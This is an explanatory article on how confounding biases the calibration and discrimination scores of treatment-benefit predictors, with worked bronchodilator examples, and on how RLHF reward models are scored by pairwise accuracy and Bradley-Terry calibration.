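# How confounding biases calibration and discrimination scores, for predictors of treatment benefit and for reward models

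## What are benefit predictors and reward models, and why does random assignment matter?

A benefit predictor is a formula or program that estimates how much a particular person would gain from a treatment. A reward model is a program that scores text from a language model, and its developers train it to give higher scores to the texts people prefer. A doctor could use a benefit predictor to decide whom to treat, and AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. Before anyone relies on either, its predictions have to be checked against data, but the data seldom come from random assignment. Usually doctors chose who got the treatment, or users and developers chose which texts were judged. These choices can make a good predictor score badly in the check, or a bad one score well.

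### One patient, two outcomes

Take a patient with lung disease whose doctor is considering a bronchodilator, a drug that widens the airways. Her breathing some months from now has two possible values: Y(1) if she takes the drug and Y(0) if she does not. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. With larger numbers standing for better breathing, her benefit from the drug is

B = Y(1) − Y(0).

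If the outcome is whether her breathing improves (1) or not (0), B can be 1 (the drug helps her), 0 (it makes no difference) or −1 (it harms her).

Only one of the patient's two outcomes ever happens, Y(1) if the doctor prescribes the drug and Y(0) if not. The difference between them therefore can't be calculated from her records, however complete they are.

We can sometimes measure the drug's effect on her by giving it to her this month and withholding it the next. Hernán and Robins (2020) explain in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, that this works only if the drug has no lingering effect in the second month, its effect is the same in both months, and her untreated breathing doesn't change in between. The last condition fails if her disease gets worse, and the method can't be used for an outcome such as death.

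The average benefit of a treatment over many people is easier to estimate than each person's benefit, but it can hide differences between people. Hernán and Robins invent a family of 20 who may or may not receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all 20 received one, and ten would also die if none did. The average effect is therefore zero, even though the transplant would save six members of the family and kill six others.

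A doctor who could tell those groups apart would do much better than one who knew only the average. A benefit predictor is meant to help with this by turning the characteristics X that the doctor knows into a predicted benefit, H = h(X). *Evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (Xia, Sadatsafavi and Gustafson, 2025) uses the bronchodilator as its running example, with obesity and severity of symptoms as X. The best possible predictor based on X returns the average benefit among patients with the same X, written E[B | X = x], where E stands for an average and the bar means "among those with". Two patients with the same X get the same prediction, even if the drug would help one and harm the other.

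Most clinical prediction models instead estimate who is at high risk of a bad outcome, so that those people can be treated first. As Xia and colleagues point out, this approach assumes that the people at highest risk also gain the most from treatment. That assumption may be false, since a patient can be at high risk precisely because treatment can no longer help her.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

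In the lung example, patients of higher socioeconomic status get the drug more often. Suppose they would also breathe better than other patients if nobody took the drug, perhaps because they have better housing or less smoke at work. Status is then a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment a person gets and the person's outcome.

To see how confounding causes bias, suppose a study has 100 better-off patients and 100 worse-off ones. The propensity, which is the probability that a patient with given characteristics gets the treatment, is 0.8 for the better-off and 0.2 for the worse-off. Without the drug, 60% of the better-off and 20% of the worse-off improve. The drug raises the improvement rate by exactly 10 percentage points in both groups.

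| | Improved, among the treated | Improved, among the untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Worse-off | 6 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

An analyst who looks only at the bottom row sees 62% against 28% and credits the drug with 34 points. The drug adds only 10. The other 24 arise because better-off patients make up 80% of the treated but only 20% of the untreated, and their chance of improving is 40 points higher with or without the drug, which gives (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.24. More data from the same clinics would not remove this bias, only estimate the same 34 points more precisely.

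Confounding makes the treatment look better than it is here, but it can also make a treatment look worse. In Hernán and Robins's example of a 20-member family, surgeons favour the sickest, giving heart transplants to 9 of the 12 members in critical condition and 4 of the other 8. Seven of the 13 recipients die (54%), compared with three of the seven others (43%), so the transplant looks harmful even though its average effect is zero.

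If a coin flip decides who gets the bronchodilator, the treated and untreated groups will each have about fifty better-off and fifty worse-off patients. With an exact split, 35 + 15 = 50 treated patients improve, compared with 30 + 10 = 40 untreated patients, and the difference of 10 points is the correct benefit. Randomisation works because the coin flip doesn't depend on status or anything else that affects breathing, including factors nobody recorded. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would have fared alike under the same treatment, so each group's results show what would have happened to the other group if its treatment had been switched.

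The coin doesn't have to be fair, or the same for everyone. If researchers use a coin that assigns treatment 80% of the time for better-off patients and 20% of the time for worse-off patients, they get the table above. They can still find the treatment's effect by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group. The difference is 10 points in both (70% against 60% among the better-off, and 30% against 20% among the worse-off). The same comparison works for ordinary clinic data if status is the only confounder and was recorded.

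It also needs overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. (Hernán and Robins call this positivity.) If doctors gave the drug to every better-off patient, the table's cell for untreated better-off patients would be empty, and the data couldn't show how those patients fare without the drug.

Analysts can often check overlap by counting, but they cannot tell from the data whether they have recorded every confounder. Suppose that surgeons prefer to give donor hearts to nonsmokers and the records do not mention smoking. The records will look the same as they would if surgeons had no such preference. To tell the difference, an analyst would need the outcomes that nobody observed.

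### Calibration and discrimination, when the outcome is there to see

A predictor is easier to score when the outcome is observed for every case, as it is with rain. Researchers usually score risk predictions on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is the ability to rank wet days above dry ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate.

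Suppose it rains on three out of every ten days throughout the year. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain on each rainy day and 10% on each dry day. Ben forecasts 30% every day.

Anna ranks the days perfectly but is badly calibrated, since it rains on all of her 30% days and none of her 10% days. Somebody who takes an umbrella only when her forecast passes 50% will get wet every time it rains. Ben is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 30% of his 30% days, but his forecasts can't help anyone pick a day for a picnic. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic (also called AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting as half. Anna scores 1 and Ben scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Anna's forecasts are also much easier to fix, because a listener who has followed her for a year can read "30%"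 as "certain", while relabelling Ben's forecasts wouldn't reveal which days are wet.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call Ben's kind of calibration "moderate", which means that among all cases with the same prediction, the outcome occurs as often as predicted. Strong calibration would require a correct probability for every combination of signs a forecaster might read, such as every pairing of barometer reading and wind direction. They consider this goal utopian.

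The difference between ranking and calibration matters in clinics too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using the records of two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and QRISK2 would select 110, so a health service that chose between the models on AUC alone would treat nearly twice as many men.

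Both scores depend on the population as well as the predictor. As Van Calster and colleagues note, a model built where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. For rain or heart attacks, researchers can collect outcomes in the population of interest and count them, but they can't count benefit directly because no patient's B ever appears in the records.

### Reward models

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

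Each item of preference data has a prompt (a user's question, for instance), two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person preferred. The reward model reads the prompt with one response and returns a single number, the score r. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is the margin, and most reward models turn it into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula:

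P(first preferred) = sigmoid(margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), where margin = r(first) − r(second).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A margin of 1 gives 0.73, a margin of 3 gives 0.95, and a margin of −1 gives 0.27. The formula comes from a model of contests in which each competitor i has a strength p_i and beats competitor j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength p_i as e^(r_i) turns this probability into the sigmoid of r_i − r_j.

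The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a score means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the amount added could even differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. The formula is also a simplification, because in its usual form it gives each response one score no matter who is judging.

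Developers train the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(margin), where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's. A margin of 2 gives a penalty of about 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives about 2.13. The model is usually a language model modified so that its last stage outputs a number instead of the next word. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, and found that a single pass over the preference data worked best.

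Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. On-policy outputs are responses sampled from the language model in its current state of training (the "policy" is the model being trained). These outputs change as training goes on, so the reward model repeatedly has to score text unlike anything in its training data.

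Reward models are usually tested by pairwise accuracy. For each labelled pair, the agreement G is 1 if the person preferred the response with the higher score and 0 if not, and accuracy is the average of G. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a recent test set for legal questions, uses accuracy as its primary measure. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 0.5. Perfect accuracy is usually impossible because people are inconsistent. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly and the true margin were 1 on every pair, even the true scores would match the labels only 73% of the time.

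Pairwise accuracy, like the related c-statistic, measures ranking but not calibration. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't change its accuracy, but it turns a predicted 73% into 99.995%. If a model is well calibrated, then among pairs where it gives the first response an 80% chance of being chosen, people choose that response about 80% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on new pairs, their calibration and their performance in use.

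A reward model's accuracy on a test set may not match its performance in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its general test set are a strong signal for best-of-N sampling, but it describes a high score as necessary, not sufficient, for reinforcement learning. One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores of different responses are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model tends to write. They also warn that measured accuracy may mislead when the prompts or responses in a test set differ a lot from the training prompts and the on-policy outputs.

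A benefit predictor and a reward model both predict the effect of a choice (drug or no drug, this response or that one) from data in which somebody made the choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a person's label for a pair of responses as a potential outcome, as in a study of treatments, and that outcome is unobserved for any pair the person was never shown.

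## How can a predictor be scored when nobody's benefit is observed?

Many benefit predictors predict a patient's outcome with and without the treatment, then return the difference. Checking the two outcome predictions against the records doesn't establish that the difference is accurate, because one model can predict outcomes better than another but benefit worse. Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*. They simulated a trial of 1,000 patients, so they knew every patient's true benefit, and fitted two models to the data. One model explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, against 26% for the other, but only 32% of the variation in true benefit, against 95% for the other. The first model included more of the characteristics that affect how patients fare, but missed one that affects how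 much they gain from treatment.

Predictions of benefit therefore need their own scores. An analyst can compute these from a randomised trial, because the trial provides an estimate of the average benefit in any group defined by characteristics recorded before treatment.

### Calibration

Suppose researchers test the bronchodilator on 800 patients, flipping a fair coin to decide who gets it. The patients come in four equally common types. A predictor developed elsewhere gives each type a predicted benefit H, the expected rise in the chance that breathing improves. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that chance differences between the trial's two arms (the treated and the untreated patients) cancel out.

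| Type of patient | Predicted benefit | Improved, treated | Improved, untreated | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not obese, mild symptoms | 0 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 |
| Obese, mild symptoms | 0.15 | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.10 |
| Not obese, severe symptoms | 0.15 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Obese, severe symptoms | 0.30 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.30 |

A benefit predictor is moderately calibrated if, for every value h that it returns,

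E[B | H = h] = h.

To check this, the analyst groups patients by their prediction and compares the treated and untreated patients within each group. Among the 400 patients with a prediction of 0.15, 110 of the 200 treated patients improved (55%) and 80 of the 200 untreated (40%), so the observed benefit is 0.15, as predicted. The predictions of 0 and 0.30 also match the observed benefit in their groups, so the predictor is moderately calibrated.

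Strong calibration requires the prediction to equal E[B | X = x], the average benefit among patients with the same characteristics. This predictor fails because its prediction of 0.15 is too high for obese patients with mild symptoms and too low for non-obese patients with severe ones. If the drug's side effects made it worth taking only for a benefit above 0.12, a doctor who followed the predictor would give it to obese patients with mild symptoms, whose average benefit is only 0.10.

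The comparison within each group is fair because H depends only on characteristics fixed before the coin flip, so treatment is as random among patients with the same prediction as it is in the whole trial. Efthimiou and colleagues add that the predictions must come from a model fitted to other patients. A model fitted to the same patients will have fitted some of the chance variation in their outcomes. Researchers with only one trial can use cross-validation, in which they divide the patients into, say, ten parts and predict the benefit in each part with a model fitted to the other nine.

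Real predictors usually return a different number for almost every patient, so analysts sort patients by H and divide them into five or ten groups. With 100 patients in each arm, an observed benefit in the table would have a standard error of about 0.07. The difference between 0.10 and 0.20 would have a standard error of about 0.10, as large as the difference, so a trial of this size could not show that the predictor falls short of strong calibration.

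Analysts often summarise the groups by fitting a straight line:

observed benefit = intercept + slope × predicted benefit.

A perfect predictor has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the predictor had returned 0, 0.30 and 0.60 for the three groups, the slope would be 0.5, because the predictions would be twice as spread out as the true benefits. Overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones, usually has this effect. If the predictor had returned 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, the slope would be 1 and the intercept −0.05, because every prediction would be too high by 0.05.

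The slope can even be negative. Efthimiou and colleagues used data from 1,032 people with depression, whom a trial had randomised either to switch to mirtazapine or to add it to their current drug. Two models predicted remission almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76. But when the researchers grouped patients by predicted benefit, the slope for the first model, a logistic regression, was negative, meaning that patients with higher predicted benefit tended to benefit less.

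In *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022) score predictions without grouping patients. They start from an estimate of each treated patient's log-odds of the outcome without treatment. They then find the multiple of the predicted effect (the slope) and the constant (the intercept) that, when added to those log-odds, best account for the outcomes that occurred. For untreated patients they do the same in reverse. In their simulations, this method gave unbiased estimates of the slope and intercept on new patients. It did poorly on the patients used to build the model, even with statistical corrections for the reuse.

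A predictor may also do worse than predicting the overall average benefit for everyone. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) includes a score that is negative when this happens. To calculate it, they take the average gap between predicted and observed benefit across groups, divide it by the gap that would result from predicting the overall average for everyone, and subtract the ratio from 1. The predictor that returned 0, 0.30 and 0.60 has an average gap of 0.15. Predicting the overall average, which is also 0.15, gives a gap of 0.075, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1, even though the predictor puts the three groups in the right order. Chen and colleagues applied this and other measures to 17 machine-learning methods, using two trials of aspirin after a stroke with about 40,000 patients in total. None of the methods was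 consistently reliable, even on patients held back from the same trial.

### Discrimination: who should get the only dose?

Suppose a doctor has one dose and two patients, picked at random from the population. She could flip a coin, or she could treat the patient with the greater predicted benefit. In *A threshold-free summary index for quantifying the capacity of covariates*, Sadatsafavi, Mansournia and Gustafson (2019) define the concentration of benefit index, C_b, as the share of the expected benefit that she would lose by flipping the coin instead of using the predictions.

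If she flips the coin, the expected benefit is the population average, E[B]. To find the expected benefit of treating the patient with the greater H, suppose one of the two patients has a prediction of h. Let F(h) be the share of the population with a prediction of h or less, and f(h) the share with a prediction of exactly h.

- The other patient has a lower prediction with probability F(h) − f(h), and then this patient gets the dose.
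- The two predictions are equal with probability f(h), and then this patient gets the dose half the time.

The patient's chance of treatment is therefore F(h) − f(h)/2. Since there are two patients, the expected benefit of the pair is twice the average of B multiplied by this chance, which is E[B η(H)], where

η(H) = 2F(H) − f(H).

If H is continuous, ties have probability zero and η(H) = 2F(H). The index is then

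C_b = 1 − E[B] / E[B η(H)].

Xia and colleagues worked out the version with ties, which the original paper had left open. In the example the calculation goes as follows.

| Prediction | Share of patients, f | F | η = 2F − f | Average benefit | Share × benefit × η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.0750 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.30 | 0.1313 |

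The last column adds up to 0.206, and the average benefit is 0.15, so C_b = 1 − 0.15/0.206 = 0.27. Flipping the coin would lose 27% of the benefit the doctor could get by following the predictor. The best possible predictor, which also separates the two middle types of patient, would score 0.29.

Doubling all the predictions would leave C_b at 0.27, because only their order matters. Reversing the order would lower it to −0.6, because the doctor would then do better by flipping the coin. If nobody's expected benefit is negative, C_b cannot exceed 0.5, because one dose can't do more good than treating both patients, which on average does twice as much good as giving the dose by coin flip. C_b can be higher if the drug harms some patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give the example of a treatment that helps women exactly as much as it harms men. With equal numbers of each, choosing by coin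 flip gives no benefit on average, so a predictor based on the patient's sex has a C_b of 1.

C_b depends on the average benefit as well as on the ranking. Suppose a better version of the drug gave every patient an extra 0.15. The predictor would rank patients just as well, and the differences in benefit between them would be the same, but C_b would fall from 0.27 to 0.16 because the coin flip would lose a smaller share of a larger total benefit. Comparing C_b between two populations can therefore mislead unless their average benefits are similar.

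To estimate C_b from a trial, Sadatsafavi and colleagues sort the patients by predicted benefit, compare the arms among the top k patients for every k, and average the results. In a trial of azithromycin, an antibiotic, for preventing flare-ups of chronic lung disease, the estimate from 1,108 patients was 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0.14 to 0.76. Estimates from small trials also tend to be too high. When they simulated trials of 400 patients in which no characteristic affected the benefit, so the true C_b was 0, the estimates for one type of model averaged 0.23. A correction for reusing the same patients reduced this only to 0.13.

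### Qini curves and rank-weighted average treatment effects

Health services seldom have enough doses for exactly half their patients. A Qini curve, which comes from marketing research, covers every level of supply. It plots the total benefit of treating the fraction q of the population with the highest predictions, divided by the size of the whole population, against q. Treating people at random would give a straight line from 0 at q = 0 to E[B] at q = 1.

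In the example, treating the top quarter yields 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, twice the 0.0375 from treating a random quarter. At three quarters the totals are 0.15 and 0.1125. The curve and the line meet when everyone is treated. The area between them is 0.028, which is half of E[B η(H)] − E[B]. This is no coincidence, because averaging over all levels of supply gives the same result as the two-patient experiment. C_b is therefore a rescaled version of the Qini area:

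C_b = 2 × area / (E[B] + 2 × area).

Unlike C_b, the area doesn't depend on the average benefit. It would still be 0.028 with the better drug that gives everyone an extra 0.15. But the area is in the units of the outcome, so you can't compare an area for breathing with one for blood pressure.

Rank-weighted average treatment effects (RATE) are a family of scores that includes this area. For each fraction q, the analyst takes the average benefit among the fraction q of patients with the highest predictions and subtracts the average benefit of everyone. In the example, the difference is 0.15 for the top quarter and 0.05 for the top three quarters. A RATE is a weighted average of these differences. Weights proportional to q give a multiple of the Qini area. Equal weights put more emphasis on the patients with the highest predictions than these do, which suits a treatment that only a few people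 can have.

A doctor with a fixed rule, such as treating everyone with a positive predicted benefit, may care only about how well that rule works. Efthimiou and colleagues estimate this from a randomized trial, in which some patients happen to get the treatment the predictor would have recommended and others get the alternative. The difference in average outcome between the two groups estimates the gain from following the predictor instead of doing the opposite. By this measure, following the logistic regression in the depression trial raised remission by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, while giving everyone the combination of drugs instead of the switch raised it by 4.7.

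All of these scores need a definition of benefit, which is harder to choose when the outcome is a length of time. In *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* (Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), the options include the gain in the chance of being alive on a given date and in expected survival time. A predictor could rank patients well under one definition and badly under the other.

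### The c-for-benefit

The c-statistic for rain compares a wet day with a dry one. In *The proposed ‘concordance-statistic for benefit’ provided a useful metric*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2018) proposed the c-for-benefit as an attempt to make the same kind of comparison for benefit. It uses matching to build a substitute for the unobserved benefits.

The c-for-benefit is computed by pairing each treated patient with a similar untreated one. A pair's observed benefit is the treated patient's outcome minus the untreated patient's, which is 1 if only the treated patient improved, −1 if only the untreated patient did, and 0 if both or neither did. Its predicted benefit is the average of the two patients' predicted benefits. The score is the probability that, of two random pairs with different observed benefits, the one with the greater observed benefit also has the greater predicted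 benefit. Ties in predicted benefit count as half.

We can pair similar patients by matching on their characteristics X or on their predicted benefit. Matching on predicted benefit is easier when there are many characteristics. For instance, *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* (Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues, 2023) ranks the patients in each arm by predicted benefit and pairs them across arms in rank order.

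Scores on this measure are usually low. In the bronchodilator example, with exact matching on type, the predictor scores 0.57 and the best possible predictor scores 0.58. Both are far below 1 because a pair's observed benefit depends mostly on luck. Van Klaveren and colleagues compared two versions of a model for treating strokes, which scored 0.584 and 0.578. These scores are lower than the 0.7 or 0.8 of a typical risk model, but a reader can't tell whether they are poor without knowing the highest score possible for the population.

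### The dispute over the c-for-benefit

The most serious objection comes from *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023), which shows that the c-for-benefit is not a proper scoring rule. This means that the best possible predictor does not always get the best score, and can even score worse than guessing. The paper recommends C_b instead, which two of its authors helped to create.

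Their example is surgery for breast cancer, with low-grade and high-grade tumours equally common. Surgery helps 74% of low-grade patients and harms 25%, for an average benefit of 0.49. It helps 68% of high-grade patients and harms 14%, for an average of 0.54. The best predictor therefore ranks high-grade patients first. But if we draw one patient of each kind, the low-grade patient has the greater benefit 23.8% of the time and the high-grade patient only 22.2%. The best predictor scores 0.491, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

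This happens because the c-for-benefit counts how often one patient gains more than another and ignores by how much. The gap between being helped and being harmed is twice the gap between being helped and being unaffected, but both count as one win. An ordinary c-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome doesn't have this problem, because its outcomes can differ by only one amount.

These percentages could not come from matched pairs, because the two members of a pair are different people whose outcomes are independent once their characteristics are fixed. But Xia and colleagues found other cases that are possible under this restriction, and one is easy to construct. Suppose treatment raises the improvement rate from 40% to 90% in half the population and from 0% to 51% in the other half. The second half gains slightly more on average, yet with exact matching a predictor that correctly ranks that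 half higher scores 0.495.

The second objection is that the true score depends on how many patients the drug helps and how many it harms, which no trial can measure. Among obese patients with severe symptoms, 50% improve with the bronchodilator and 20% without it. The drug could help 30% of them and harm nobody, or help 50% and harm 20%. Both possibilities give the same trial results and the same average benefit, but different probabilities that one patient gains more than another. C_b is the same in both cases because it uses only averages.

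Xia and colleagues also show that the choice of matching method can change the score. In a large set of simulated populations, matching on X and matching on predicted benefit usually gave scores within 0.05 of each other, but the scores differed by as much as 0.25.

The proponents had already stated that they assume a patient's two outcomes are independent given the characteristics, which settles the second objection by assumption. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* (Maas, Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2023) revises the method to address the objection about matching. It matches patients on characteristics and defines a pair's predicted benefit as the treated patient's predicted outcome with treatment minus the untreated patient's predicted outcome without it, so that prediction and observation refer to the same two people. The main objection remains,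 because the old and new versions are identical when matching is exact, and the best predictor in the example above still scores 0.495.

A drawback of the revision is that it can credit a predictor for differences in outcome that the drug didn't cause. In the bronchodilator table, matching on predicted benefit could pair a treated obese patient with mild symptoms (60% improve) with an untreated non-obese patient with severe symptoms (30% improve). The expected difference between them is 0.30, of which 0.10 is due to the drug and 0.20 to the untreated patient being sicker. Under the original method, that 0.20 is noise, which tends to pull the score towards 0.5. Matching on characteristics makes such poor matches less likely, but where they remain, the revised method credits the predictor for foreseeing the whole 0.30.

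Hoogland and colleagues found both errors in simulations, where the original version scored slightly too low and the revised version too high. They propose a version without matching. The analyst fits models of the outcome in both arms of the new data, uses them to calculate how likely one patient in each pair is to benefit more than the other, and checks whether the predictor ranks the patients accordingly. This version was nearly unbiased and had the smallest errors of the methods they tried. The choice of version can change how a real model is judged. When they used 3,035 patients from a stroke trial to score a model that assumed the same relative effect for everyone, it got 0.49 on the original version, 0.54 on the revised one and 0.51 on the one without matching.

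Their version estimates the same quantity better, but the first two objections still apply. It multiplies the probabilities of a patient's two outcomes as if they were independent, and the best predictor can still score worse than a guess. C_b or the Qini area is the safer choice for ranking patients by average benefit.

Matched pairs can be used to check calibration as well as ranking. Maas and colleagues draw a smooth curve of observed against predicted benefit across the pairs and measure its average distance from perfect calibration. They tested this measure by simulating outcomes from a known model, then distorting the model, for example by doubling the drug's effect. The average distance was 0.002 for the true model and at least 0.043 for the distorted ones. They also adapted the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities, which combines calibration and discrimination.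 This score separated the models less clearly, at 0.218 for the true model and at least 0.220 for the distorted ones.

### Where the scores rely on the coin flip

Each calculation needs random assignment only to estimate the benefit. An analyst can compute H, sort the patients and find F, f and η from the patients' characteristics, without knowing who got the drug or what happened to them.

For calibration, that step is to take people with the same prediction and subtract the untreated patients' average outcome from the treated patients' average. The subtraction is valid if the coin gives all of these people the same chance of treatment. C_b, the Qini curve and RATE use the same subtraction, once for the whole population to get E[B] and again for the patients above each cut-off. An error in the subtraction can therefore enter both the numerator and the denominator of C_b.

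The c-for-benefit relies on randomisation because it uses an untreated patient to estimate how a matched treated patient would have fared without treatment. Matching makes the two alike only in recorded characteristics, while randomisation balances the unrecorded ones on average. Hoogland and colleagues' version also relies on randomisation, since it uses a model of untreated patients to predict how treated patients would have fared without the drug. Efthimiou and colleagues' test of a treatment rule needs randomisation to determine which patients get the treatment that the rule recommends. If doctors choose the treatment, the patients whose treatment agrees with the rule may differ from the others in ways that affect their outcomes, and those differences will raise or lower the predictor's score.

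## What does confounding do to the two scores?

Suppose an analyst wants to score a benefit predictor on records from clinics where better-off patients get the bronchodilator more often. The records show obesity and symptoms (X) but not socioeconomic status (Z). She can compare treated and untreated patients with the same X, but the treated ones will still be better off on average. In their 2025 paper on observational data, Xia and colleagues define the error in this naive comparison as

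bias(X) = naive difference given X − E[B | X],

where the naive difference is the average outcome of the treated patients with characteristics X minus that of the untreated ones. Calibration and C_b both depend on average benefits, so the errors in both scores follow from bias(X).

### Four types of patient

Xia and colleagues invented a population in which every true value is known. The drug goes to 88% of better-off patients and 12% of worse-off ones. With the drug, better-off patients improve 31 percentage points more often than worse-off patients of the same type, and without it 6 points less often. The parameters of the population give these values, where benefit is the change in the chance of improving:

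| Type of patient | Share of patients | Better-off, within type | True benefit | Naive difference | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not obese, mild symptoms | 27% | 44% | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Obese, mild symptoms | 18% | 19% | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Not obese, severe symptoms | 26% | 67% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Obese, severe symptoms | 28% | 64% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The first row shows where the bias comes from. Among non-obese patients with mild symptoms, 44% are better-off overall, compared with 85% of those who got the drug and 10% of those who didn't. The treated group therefore improves more often than all patients of this type would on the drug, by 0.314 × (0.85 − 0.44) = 0.13. The untreated group also improves more often than all patients of this type would without the drug, but only by 0.02, because worse-off patients improve slightly more often than better-off patients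 when untreated. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the drug's benefit by 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11.

The bias is smaller for patients with severe symptoms because about two thirds of them are better-off. Even if all the treated patients were better-off, they couldn't differ much from patients with severe symptoms as a whole.

All four naive differences are too high, and one has the wrong sign. On average, the drug harms obese patients with mild symptoms, but it appears to help them in the clinic data.

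### The calibration curve

To check calibration, the analyst takes everyone with a prediction of h and averages the naive differences of the types in that group. Each naive difference is the true average benefit plus the bias, so

naive E[B | H = h] = E[B | H = h] + E[bias(X) | H = h].

Confounding moves the calibration curve up or down at each prediction by the average bias among the patients who receive that prediction. One of the predictors that Xia and colleagues test, h2, predicts benefits of −0.13, 0.03 and 0.25, with 0.03 for both middle types of patient. It is moderately calibrated, since the true average benefit across those two types is 0.03. The average bias in that group is 0.09, so the naive estimate of their benefit is 0.12, and h2 appears to underestimate it.

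The same check can make a worse predictor look better than it is. Predictor h1 scores patients 0 if they have neither obesity nor severe symptoms, 0.5 if they have one, and 1 if they have both. It overestimates the treatment benefit by 0.13, 0.47 and 0.75 in these three groups, but the naive check puts the errors at only 0.02, 0.38 and 0.68.

Biases of opposite sign can also cancel. If the bias were 0.10 for obese patients with mild symptoms and −0.07 for non-obese patients with severe ones, the average over the two types would be about zero. The calibration curve for h2 would then be correct at 0.03, although the naive difference would be wrong for both types.

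The formula assumes that the analyst compares patients within each type before averaging. In a randomised trial she can skip this step and pool everyone with the same prediction, but in clinic data pooling lets X confound the comparison as well. For example, of the two types with a prediction of 0.03, the drug goes to 63% of the non-obese patients with severe symptoms but only 27% of the obese patients with mild ones, because more of the first group are better-off. Patients with severe symptoms also improve much less often, with or without the drug. When the analyst pools the two types, 41.9% of treated patients improved and 50.5% of untreated ones, a difference of −0.09. The true benefit is 0.03 and the comparison within types gives 0.12, so the naive estimate can be too high or too low depending on how she groups the patients.

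### A predictor that always passes its own test

Suppose a developer builds a predictor from the same clinics' records, also without adjusting for status. With enough data, the predictor will return the naive difference for each type: −0.02, 0.07, 0.16 and 0.32. Xia and colleagues call this predictor h4. If the analyst then checks it with the naive comparison, the observed benefits are the same four numbers, so the calibration looks perfect.

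The prediction and the check are the same quantity, E[B | X] + bias(X), so they must agree however large the bias is. Testing on held-out patients can reveal overfitting to chance patterns, but it can't reveal this bias, because status affected doctors' treatment choices in the same way for those patients.

h4 actually overestimates the benefit for every type. Its average prediction is 0.14, while the average benefit is 0.05. A doctor who treated everyone with a positive prediction would give the drug to obese patients with mild symptoms and harm them on average. The best possible predictor, h3, returns the true benefit for each type but fails the naive check because it appears to underestimate the benefit everywhere. An analyst who chose between the two on naive calibration would wrongly pick h4.

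Developers do build and test benefit models on the same non-randomised data. Kou (2026), in *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?*, studied a national programme in Singapore that gives people with high blood pressure a monitor to use at home. Kou matched 7,278 participants to similar non-participants on recorded characteristics such as age, past blood pressure and prescriptions, trained five models on 80% of the pairs, and tested them on the rest. For the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the best model predicted that the programme would raise the rate of controlled blood pressure by an average of 18 percentage points, and the observed difference was 19. In all four patient groups Kou compared, the average prediction lay within the 95% interval of the observed difference.

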